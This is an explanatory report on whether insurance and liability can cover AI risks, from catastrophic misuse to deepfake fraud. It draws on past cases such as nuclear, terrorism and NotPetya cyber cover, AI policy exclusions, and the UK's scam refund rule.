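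Selling policies in different countries and industries protects an insurer against hurricanes, but it doesn't help much against cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that companies everywhere rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. They expect the same problem with AI, because most companies that use it depend on models from a handful of developers.

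The insurer may not know the odds, either. In the pool of 100 catastrophes, the right premium is about $900 million if each has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance and about $450 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. With an ordinary new risk, insurers sell small policies and use the claims to work out the right price. Trout notes that they can't do this with catastrophes, where the first claim might bankrupt them, so they typically leave the market.

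Moral hazard is another obstacle. A policy that repaid the company's whole $20 billion loss would, like a guaranteed government rescue, leave it no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. The insurer could restore that reason by charging less for good safeguards or refusing to cover a company without them, but only if it could judge the safeguards.

Insurers that can't judge their customers' risk also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most cover. Suppose half the customers have a 1% chance of losing $1 million and the other half a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $20,000. The safer customers expect to lose only $10,000, so some of them leave, and the insurer has to raise its price for the riskier group that remains. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than an insurer does, so the same could happen with AI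 insurance.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should happen by chance and independently of each other, the insurer should be able to estimate them, and the largest possible loss should be limited. Premiums should be affordable, and the policy shouldn't reward deliberate or careless harm. Card fraud comes close to meeting all six conditions. Catastrophic AI misuse clearly fails two, because insurers can't estimate the losses or offer affordable premiums, and it may fail others.

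### Four earlier cases

| Risk | Turning point | Did private cover return unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | First commercial plants, 1950s | No, it began with a government scheme |
| Terrorism | September 2001 | No, Congress created a backstop |
| Cyberattacks | NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, but with limits and exclusions for the largest attacks |
| Pandemics | Covid-19, 2020 | Life cover never left, but cover for lockdown losses is rare |

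American utilities at first largely refused to build nuclear plants because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and promised public money for losses above the insured amount. In return, insurers pooled their capital in a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers. Trout found that the business has been profitable, but policy limits protect the insurers from catastrophic losses. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum coverage has hardly grown since 1957.

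Before September 2001, commercial insurance policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Banks often refuse to lend without insurance, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes major building projects and commercial aviation stalling as a result.

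Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which has the government share very large losses with insurers. It meant the programme to be temporary but has renewed it four times, according to the business group BENS (2024). The programme expires at the end of 2027, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes support in both parties for extending it another seven years. The industry's share of losses is set at $58 billion for 2026, roughly what the 2001 attacks would cost insurers in today's money (PolicyRisk, *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026*). Congress has never let the programme lapse for long, so nobody knows whether insurers would now keep offering terrorism cover without it.

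Cyber insurance survived its worst shock, the NotPetya worm, without a public backstop. The worm spread in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that the drug company Merck used. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in the dispute that followed, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The food company Mondelez lost more than $100 million, and SC Media puts the worldwide cost at up to $10 billion.

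Merck had property insurance for up to $1.75 billion, above a $150 million deductible. The policies covered damage to data but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that the attackers very likely worked for Russia, and most of the insurers refused to pay. About $700 million was still in dispute when the court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply. The trial judge had pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the wording to exclude them.

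Merck settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the insurers' appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in October 2022 (Wood, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, 2022).

In 2022, Lloyd's, a London market where many insurers sell cover, told them to deal explicitly with state-backed cyberattacks, which it fears could cause failures across many customers at once. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) tightened the rules by requiring standard cyber policies there, from 2025, to exclude state-backed attacks that are part of a war. An insurer that wants to cover those attacks must do so separately and explicitly. Outside war, insurers can still cover smaller state-backed attacks, as well as some losses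 from an attack that seriously impairs a country, as long as the losses occur elsewhere.

The cyber insurance market has kept growing, and Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts worldwide premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026. But BIS, the central banks' international organisation, cites an estimate that cyber insurance covers only about 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents. Large US companies buy an average of about $120 million of cover, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* reports that about ten losses a year exceed that amount. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that private reinsurance cannot solve the problem and that the federal terrorism insurance programme doesn't suit cyber risk, and it wants Congress to create a separate federal scheme.

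Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well because they already modelled pandemics, and some regulators required them to hold capital against one. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Insurers have mostly excluded pandemics from these policies since then.

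Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price catastrophic risks fairly well once they have recognised them, but do badly when a risk takes them by surprise. For example, a 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate.

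This is encouraging, but premiums for rare losses also have to cover the cost of capital. Unless the 1981 study allowed for that, insurers may have put the chance of an accident below 1 in 400. Trout also notes that US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. That is weak evidence of good pricing, because Merck and Mondelez claimed their NotPetya losses on property policies, which the cyber figures probably leave out. Even if insurers can estimate a catastrophic risk, they may not have the capital to cover it.

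### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing losses. It can inspect clients, charge careful ones less, refuse careless ones or pay for safety research. But insurance also gives clients less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard, so its overall effect on safety could go either way.

American Nuclear Insurers is the best example of an insurer improving safety. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more where it finds weaknesses. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports. Trout cites studies suggesting that pollution insurance made catastrophic accidents, such as large leaks from storage tanks, less likely, but did little good for small, frequent pollution and sometimes made things worse.

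Trout expects insurers to do the most for safety under certain conditions:

- **Large policies and few clients.** Inspecting one client with a $500 million policy costs much less than inspecting 5,000 clients with $100,000 each.
- **A specialist insurer, or one that its clients own.** Specialists know the industry, and clients who own their insurer benefit directly from preventing losses.
- **Little competition.** Otherwise a rival can wait for an insurer to make a client safer, then win the client with a lower price.
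- **Clear liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence.** Otherwise it may be cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent accidents.

Cyber insurance meets few of these conditions. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping insurers would find out which defences worked and reward clients for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this largely didn't happen. Insurers had poor data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can't show, for example, that a company requires a second login step but forgot to turn it on for some old accounts.

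According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security doesn't lower the premium. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to raise prices sharply. Trout describes insurers providing lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, so that the findings can't become evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's costs, but makes it harder for the client to prevent the next attack.

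Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require specific defences, such as a second login step and software that monitors laptops for attacks. Global Finance reports anecdotal evidence that companies that can't demonstrate their security pay much more or can't get cover. Even crude pricing can help a little, because a company that takes on more risk by growing has to pay a higher premium.

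*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulated 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. When companies chose their own security spending, the gangs grew rich by attacking the weakest companies and eventually ruined everyone. Requiring every company to buy insurance made almost no difference. Requiring each company to spend at least 2% of its resources on security, about double the usual level, made attacks unprofitable early on, and the gangs soon stopped attacking.

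The researchers say the simulation isn't a realistic forecast. In its main version, companies can lose wealth but never earn more. The simulated insurers mainly set prices and pay claims, so the result is evidence against the idea that cover alone improves security, but not against the idea that insurers can improve it by inspecting clients and insisting on defences.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Schwarcz and Wolff base their case on a competitive market with many clients and low limits, where Trout would also expect insurers to do little. The nuclear example comes from a compulsory scheme with one specialist insurer and a strong public regulator, so it's hard to tell how much of the safety improvement was due to the insurer.

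Trout agrees that insurers won't do the same for frontier AI on their own. He proposes compulsory cover or an insurer that developers own together, because he expects ordinary insurers to exclude AI catastrophes once they notice the risk. An insurer that has excluded a loss has no financial reason to help prevent it. Even a willing insurer would struggle with deliberate misuse, since attackers can change their methods to get around the defences it requires.

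## Which AI risks do insurers cover, exclude or leave unclear?

Insurers sell cover for everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot that invents a discount, but only in modest amounts. Some now exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Most haven't changed their wording, so it is hard to tell what they would pay for until someone makes a claim. A mass-casualty attack would cost far more than any AI policy would pay, so insurers have little reason to reward a company for preventing one.

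### Policies that don't mention AI

Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. Romanosky and Robinson read the policy wording that US insurers had filed with state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. Some insurers exclude AI losses and some cover them explicitly, but most do neither. The same insurer may exclude AI from one kind of policy and not mention it in another.

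The researchers found the exclusions directly in the filings but identified the silent insurers by elimination, so that group is harder to measure. The filings come only from the admitted market, which is made up of state-licensed insurers, and nobody had filed a standalone AI policy there. Leung and colleagues, who mapped the AI insurance market in spring 2026, found several AI products in the surplus lines market, where insurers take on unusual risks and buyers may have less protection if their insurer fails.

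Insurers call the unclear cases "silent AI". Suppose an AI assistant gives a shop fitter the wrong load limit, and a shelf collapses on a customer. The fitter's liability policy covers injuries to other people and doesn't mention AI, so the fitter expects the insurer to pay. The insurer may reply that the mistake was bad professional advice, which the policy excludes. RAND concludes that silence about AI keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. Such disputes can be slow. Merck's claim over the NotPetya cyberattack took more than six years to settle. Insurers can lose from silence too, because they may have to pay for a risk they never charged for.

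Many policies that don't mention AI probably do cover ordinary AI losses. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, and that courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already provide some cover and explicit AI cover should grow the way cyber insurance did. Their forecast is reasonable for losses of a size that insurers already handle, but much less reassuring about catastrophes, which ordinary policies restrict in other ways.

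RAND also found that the lawsuits and the recorded harms mostly concern different things. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. A liability insurer pays when someone sues its customer, so its claims may mostly concern copyright even if deepfakes do more damage.

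### How insurers exclude AI

The standard American wording comes from Verisk, a company whose ISO unit drafts policy forms for insurers to use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional clauses for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's summary of them:

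- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition includes any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Some AI may still fall outside it. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI camera that passes a whole run of defective products, which could lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. A camera that only sorts good parts from bad ones doesn't obviously create content, although an insurer might argue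 that its result is a "response".

The words "arising out of" could cause as much trouble. If a company uses a chatbot to draft ladder instructions, a human editor approves them and a customer falls, it isn't clear whether the injury arose out of AI. Leung and colleagues counted only the three threats that the Verisk wording plainly excludes, but they warn that a literal reading would exclude far more.

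W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, went further with an exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It removes cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI, including AI-generated content, staff training and what a company tells the public about its AI. An executive sued by shareholders for exaggerating the company's AI abilities, or for disclosing too little about them, would have no cover. Leung and colleagues also list AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia among the insurers that have filed AI exclusions. Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude drawings and specifications produced by AI, citing error rates from research on legal and general-purpose AI tools. Those rates may be a poor guide to errors in drawings.

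Nobody has published how many policies contain these clauses. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had added the AI exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Jergler that he didn't know either. Counting filed exclusions could overstate the reduction in cover, because an insurer may file one and rarely use it. It could also miss some reductions. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through revised definitions or application questions, without adding a clause labelled as an AI exclusion.

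Lam argues that exclusions help customers as well as insurers, because an underwriter who can't exclude AI might refuse to insure the business. Verisk sells the forms, so it has an interest in that argument. The broker Marsh has the opposite interest, since it earns money by arranging cover. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Competition may limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies harder to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

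### Policies written for AI

Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, such as hallucination (an AI system making up facts), biased decisions and deepfake fraud. They compared each threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents up to May 2026. Three people independently judged whether each product covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or had no known position.

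Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no known position. Among the other 461, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53%, left it unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. The researchers call the 53% an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. Insurers settle claims according to the contract, which might be narrower.

The main products that cover AI explicitly are aimed at different kinds of loss.

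| Seller | What the cover is for | Advertised limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AI agents that make things up, leak data or infringe intellectual property | $50 million |
| Armilla | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Set for each guarantee |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | Part of a cyber policy |
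| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement through training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Part of a cyber policy |

Several of the sellers are start-ups that design and sell cover, while established insurers, many in the Lloyd's market, carry the risk. AIUC employs Trout. All the descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest.

The products don't simply follow the record of past harm. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This is some evidence against the idea that insurance money goes only to visible losses. But a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the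 news, so the incident record may miss most cases. Drift is also easy to write into a contract because the buyer and seller can agree on a measure of accuracy. Software companies that guarantee their products' accuracy also have a commercial reason to insure that guarantee.

Researchers disagree about how insurable AI is, partly because some treat it as one risk and others as many. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 analysis in which the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, judged that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Leung and colleagues used six tests of their own and found that hallucination and drift each pass all of them. Both judgements can be right, because an insurer may be able to estimate the cost of one chatbot's mistakes but not the cost of every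 chatbot making the same mistake on the same day.

### When one model fails everywhere

If an update makes a widely used model unreliable, or a regulator takes it off the market, all the businesses that use it could claim at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new problem AI has created for insurance theory. None of the 26 products covers an insurer's combined losses from such an event.

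Insurers already cope with some events that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes. A contract can use a hurricane's name, path and wind speed to define when a payment is due, but a faulty model update has no agreed measure of severity. Leung and colleagues think this is why nobody has yet issued an AI catastrophe bond, which would pass the loss to investors when a defined event occurs. They expect insurers to respond first by lowering coverage limits for failures that trace back to a single model provider, or by excluding such failures.

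RAND describes other ways that AI losses could pile up. An attack that works against one AI system may work against many, and AI can make existing cyberattacks faster. A single court ruling could also make a common use of AI illegal, exposing every company that had adopted it.

These are mostly losses to businesses that use AI. But the victims of an engineered pandemic might never have used the model that helped cause it, and the model might have worked as the attacker wanted. Insurers could therefore find a way to cover shared model failures and still leave catastrophic misuse uninsured.

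### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers need much more cover than the businesses that use their models. In a January 2026 essay, Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance because insurers were "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced. Those lawsuits are for far smaller harms than an engineered pandemic. Trout also says that insurers don't want to explicitly cover AI catastrophes. His employer would gain if developers or governments concluded that they needed specialist AI insurance, but the low coverage limits that AI insurers advertise are consistent with his account.

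Even the largest conventional policies would cover only a small part of the catastrophe in the earlier example. Trout's $20 billion ceiling is what a company might reach by combining several of the biggest policies sold, which cover airlines and nuclear operators and seem to be in the low billions of dollars each. Nobody is offering an AI developer that much. All US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of spare capital for all unexpected losses, including hurricanes and car crashes, and a single $500 billion claim would use up nearly half of it.

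According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, with trillions more in economic fallout if insurers withdrew cover and businesses lost confidence in AI. AIUC benefits if its customers find the $100 billion figure alarming, but that figure is also 2,000 times the $50 million limit on AIUC's own policy.

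Trout expects large AI developers to set up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can help a company put money aside and manage its claims, but the parent still bears the loss, so the captive can't pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the group. It is also not independent enough to act as an outside check on safety. Smaller developers may have to pay very high premiums or go without insurance.

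OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building more capable models without enough insurance, so the lack of it does not seem to be holding them back. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This may be true of a company whose customers or lenders insist on insurance. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically required to sell AI to large businesses, but a developer can meet that requirement with policies that exclude catastrophes.

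### A deepfake fraud and a mass-casualty attack

In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate executives of Arup, a British engineering firm, and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Suppose a company with the full range of insurance policies suffered the same fraud. Suppose also that an attacker used a developer's AI model to help make a pathogen that killed 5,000 people, and the families sued the developer for $10 million per death, or $50 billion in total.

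The fraud victim wants insurance to replace the money it lost, while the developer wants cover for other people's claims against it. The table shows which policies might pay in each case, but these are judgements, and the wording of a particular policy could change them.

| Policy | Deepfake fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Possibly, after a dispute | No, nobody stole from the developer |
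| Cyber | Yes, if it covers fraudulent payment instructions | Usually not |
| Deepfake response | Yes, but only the cost of responding | No |
| General liability | No, the loss is the company's own | Possibly, unless it excludes generative AI |
| AI liability | Probably not, as the criminals' AI caused the loss | Possibly, up to $25 million or $50 million |
| Victims' life insurance | Not relevant | Usually yes |

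The fraud victim has a fair chance of recovering at least some of its money. Its crime insurer might object that the employee made the transfer voluntarily, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Leung and colleagues add that insurers and customers disagree about whether an AI-generated message counts as a "direct" communication from a criminal, which some policies require. Coalition's cyber policy avoids some of these arguments by naming deepfakes. Its separate deepfake endorsement pays for the response to an incident, but coverage for the stolen money still depends on the wording for fraudulent transfers.

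The developer's coverage is much worse. Cyber policies typically exclude bodily injury, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. General liability policies cover it, but the CG 40 47 clause would remove that cover. Even without the clause, the insurer might rely on an exclusion for terrorism or infectious disease. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would therefore fall under an exclusion even if the policy never mentioned AI.

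An AI liability policy is the developer's best chance of explicit cover. Leung and colleagues found six products whose sellers claim they cover jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. But none of their 55 threats is a mass-casualty attack, and the sellers mostly had business losses in mind. If an insurer paid the full $50 million, each family would receive $10,000 of the $10 million it had claimed. The families would first have to show that the developer was liable, which may be difficult when a criminal carried out the attack.

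Life insurers would probably pay many of the families regardless of who was to blame. These payouts wouldn't give the developer any reason to improve its safeguards, because life insurers have no contract with the developer, so they can't charge it more for a dangerous model.

### Does this cover reward better defences?

An insurer can reward a defence with a lower premium, but the discount can't sensibly exceed the claims the defence prevents. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard would cut a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by a tenth. The table shows how much the safeguard would save different insurers and society each year.

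| Who bears the loss | Loss covered | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a $50 million limit | $50 million | $5,000 |
| Insurers at Trout's outer limit | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Society | $500 billion | $50 million |

A $5,000 discount will not persuade a company to spend $10 million on a safeguard. Even if insurers provided all the cover that Trout thinks possible, the safeguard would save them only a fifth of its cost. If an insurer covered all of the $50 million the company loses to fraud each year, a control that cut fraud by a tenth would save the insurer $5 million a year, enough to justify a large discount or help pay for the control.

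Some AI insurers ask for better defences. AIUC links its cover to an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only if the customer can show that it complies with the Act's governance rules, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Trout argues that insurers can test AI systems more cheaply than they could test nuclear plants, because they can attack a live system and see what happens. An insurer that covers jailbreaks has a reason to run such tests, and better defences against jailbreaks might also stop someone seeking help with a weapon.

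The benefit is probably small, because many of the customers are businesses that use AI models rather than the developers that train them. A shop can stop its chatbot from promising refunds, but it can't remove knowledge of pathogens from the model behind it. The shop's insurer would also focus on refunds, leaked customer data and other possible claims, and would have no financial reason to pay experts to test the model's knowledge of viruses.

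A developer whose policy excludes catastrophes still stands to lose everything it owns if one happens, so it has as much reason to prevent it as it would without insurance. A policy that doesn't mention catastrophes could be worse than one that clearly excludes them if it leads the developer to count on a payout that the insurer has neither priced into the premium nor agreed to make.

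## What do companies buy against AI-enabled fraud and hacking?

Companies buy payment monitoring, identity checks and protection for their own AI systems. They spend most readily when a theft would come out of their own accounts, and less when customers or other companies would bear the loss. This pattern holds even for frequent, well-recorded crimes, so companies underfund protection against common risks as well as tail risks.

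### What the FBI counted in 2025

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money, for another $3 billion.

The centre's annual report had a separate section on AI for the first time. It linked AI to 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses and an average of $40,000 per complaint. The centre received just over a million complaints in total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), so the average loss across all complaints was about $20,000. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, or victims who lose more may look harder for an explanation.

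The FBI says its count of AI-assisted fraud may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who don't realise a voice was fake won't mention AI in their complaints, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the bureau's view that fakes are getting harder to detect. The FBI confirmed that AI played a part in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. If AI played a part in a quarter of those losses, AI-related investment scams alone would account for more than $2 billion.

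Some of the 22,364 complaints may mention AI even though it made little difference to the fraud, for instance because the victim bought shares in a fake AI company. Exaggeration affects the FBI's total less than it affects the survey estimates discussed earlier. The FBI adds up complaints without scaling them to the whole population, so a false claim counts only once.

### Who loses the money

If a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick an employee into sending company money, the employer usually bears the loss, as Arup did in 2024. If a thief gets into a customer's bank account and moves the money, the bank often has to refund it. But customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves may have to bear the loss, because they authorised the payment.

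An employer can protect itself fairly cheaply, for example by requiring a second person to approve large transfers. A customer who has been fooled by a caller has few defences, but the customer's bank can compare the payment with the customer's usual behaviour, and the receiving bank can notice an account that collects transfers from strangers and empties within minutes. Whether banks make these checks depends partly on who pays for the fraud.

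Suppose a bank could prevent £4 million of scams a year with a system that costs £1 million. A bank that refunds nobody gains nothing from buying it except some happier customers. A bank that has to pay half of each loss saves £2 million, so it buys the system. But it would turn down the same system at £3 million, even though the system would save the bank, its customers and other banks £4 million in total.

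### Britain's refund rule

Scams that trick victims into sending the money themselves cost British consumers £460 million in 2023. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, and its members returned 68% of their customers' losses that year. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) required payment firms to refund victims of most such scams within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm must normally pay the victim within five business days, and the receiving firm covers half. Firms can refuse refunds to customers who were not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

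The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the effect. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the months before firms knew the final rule with the first year after it took effect.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million of payments | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
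| Yearly losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover | £21 million | £60 million |

Losses to domestic scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detecting and preventing fraud. Including claims handling and paperwork, the extra cost was £44 million to £56 million. Their total refunds didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

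The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group, and Frontier Economics could not say exactly how much of the fall in fraud the rule caused. The best evidence for its effect is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose under it. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of the first group would probably have improved anyway, since their controls were weak and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one.

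Interviews support the idea that liability made a difference. One firm that had not been in the voluntary code said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review of its defences, and it bought new machine-learning models and began holding back risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims said the rule mainly sped up existing plans, except for their checks on accounts that receive stolen money. Before the rule, the firms holding those accounts generally paid nothing.

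The regulator had also tried publishing how much fraud each large banking group suffered and how much it refunded. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few said the figures were an important reason to invest. In this case, making losses more visible did much less to encourage investment than changing who paid for them.

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule also prevented £18 million of scams that take a long time to come to light, which would make the total reduction £91 million. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, subtracting that and the firms' costs leaves between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The consultancy still thinks the rule was worth having, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without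 it. That is plausible, but one year of data isn't enough to be sure, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them.

Moral hazard doesn't seem to have been a big problem. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, and firms rejected just 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had made up the scam. A few firms suspect that more claims are false than they can prove.

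Critics call the rule an "expensive refund mechanism" that doesn't stop scams at their source, according to Payment Expert (2026). The fall in losses is evidence against the first criticism, but the second is stronger. About 69% of these scams, and 30% of the money lost, start on online platforms such as social media. Another 12% of scams and 31% of losses start with phone calls and texts. The rule doesn't make the platforms or phone companies pay, so a social network that spent £1 million on checking its advertisers and prevented £4 million of scams would save nothing.

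The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms criminals use. The banks' response to published figures suggests the data may have little effect unless platforms fear losing customers or expect the government to make them liable too.

### What the money buys

The payment firms in Frontier Economics' evaluation mostly bought or built better monitoring. Their systems score each payment by how much it differs from the customer's normal behaviour, and may delay a risky one while staff call the customer. Twelve of 23 firms said they used outside suppliers. The founder of a fraud-technology company told the evaluators that investor presentations now mention the refund rule as a reason to back such companies. But several firms said they had planned to buy the technology anyway.

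A bank can stop a transfer to a suspicious account whether the voice on the phone was real or cloned, so nobody has to recognise a deepfake. Other products try to detect the fake itself. Deepfake detectors search audio or video for signs that it is machine-made, while identity checks may require a new customer to turn their head on camera and then compare the face with a passport photo. Both have to keep improving as fakes do. Calling a colleague back on a known number costs almost nothing and works even against a perfect fake, as long as staff do it.

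Companies also pay to protect their own AI systems, which can hold valuable data and have permission to act on it. In the Gartner forecast given earlier, worldwide spending on this protection grows by about 70% in 2027. Because the protection mostly benefits the buyer, companies have good reason to pay for it even without new rules.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). The theft was about seven times the total losses the FBI linked to AI in 2025.

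AI's role in the Binance hack is debatable. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, better AI security might have stopped the attack at one step, but so might ordinary checks on what staff install on their computers.

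The loss fell on Binance, which said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. It therefore had to find about $6.2 billion, from its own funds or by recovering stolen coins. A company in that position has plenty of reason to defend itself even against a rare event. Suppose it faced a 1-in-50 chance each year of such a theft and could halve that chance for $50 million a year. It would avoid more than $60 million a year in expected losses, which exceeds the cost of the defence.

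Binance had a reason to spend on security, but the theft still happened. It may have spent too little, spent on the wrong defences or met very capable attackers. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Police can't easily arrest hackers who work for a foreign government, so a company's own precautions matter more.

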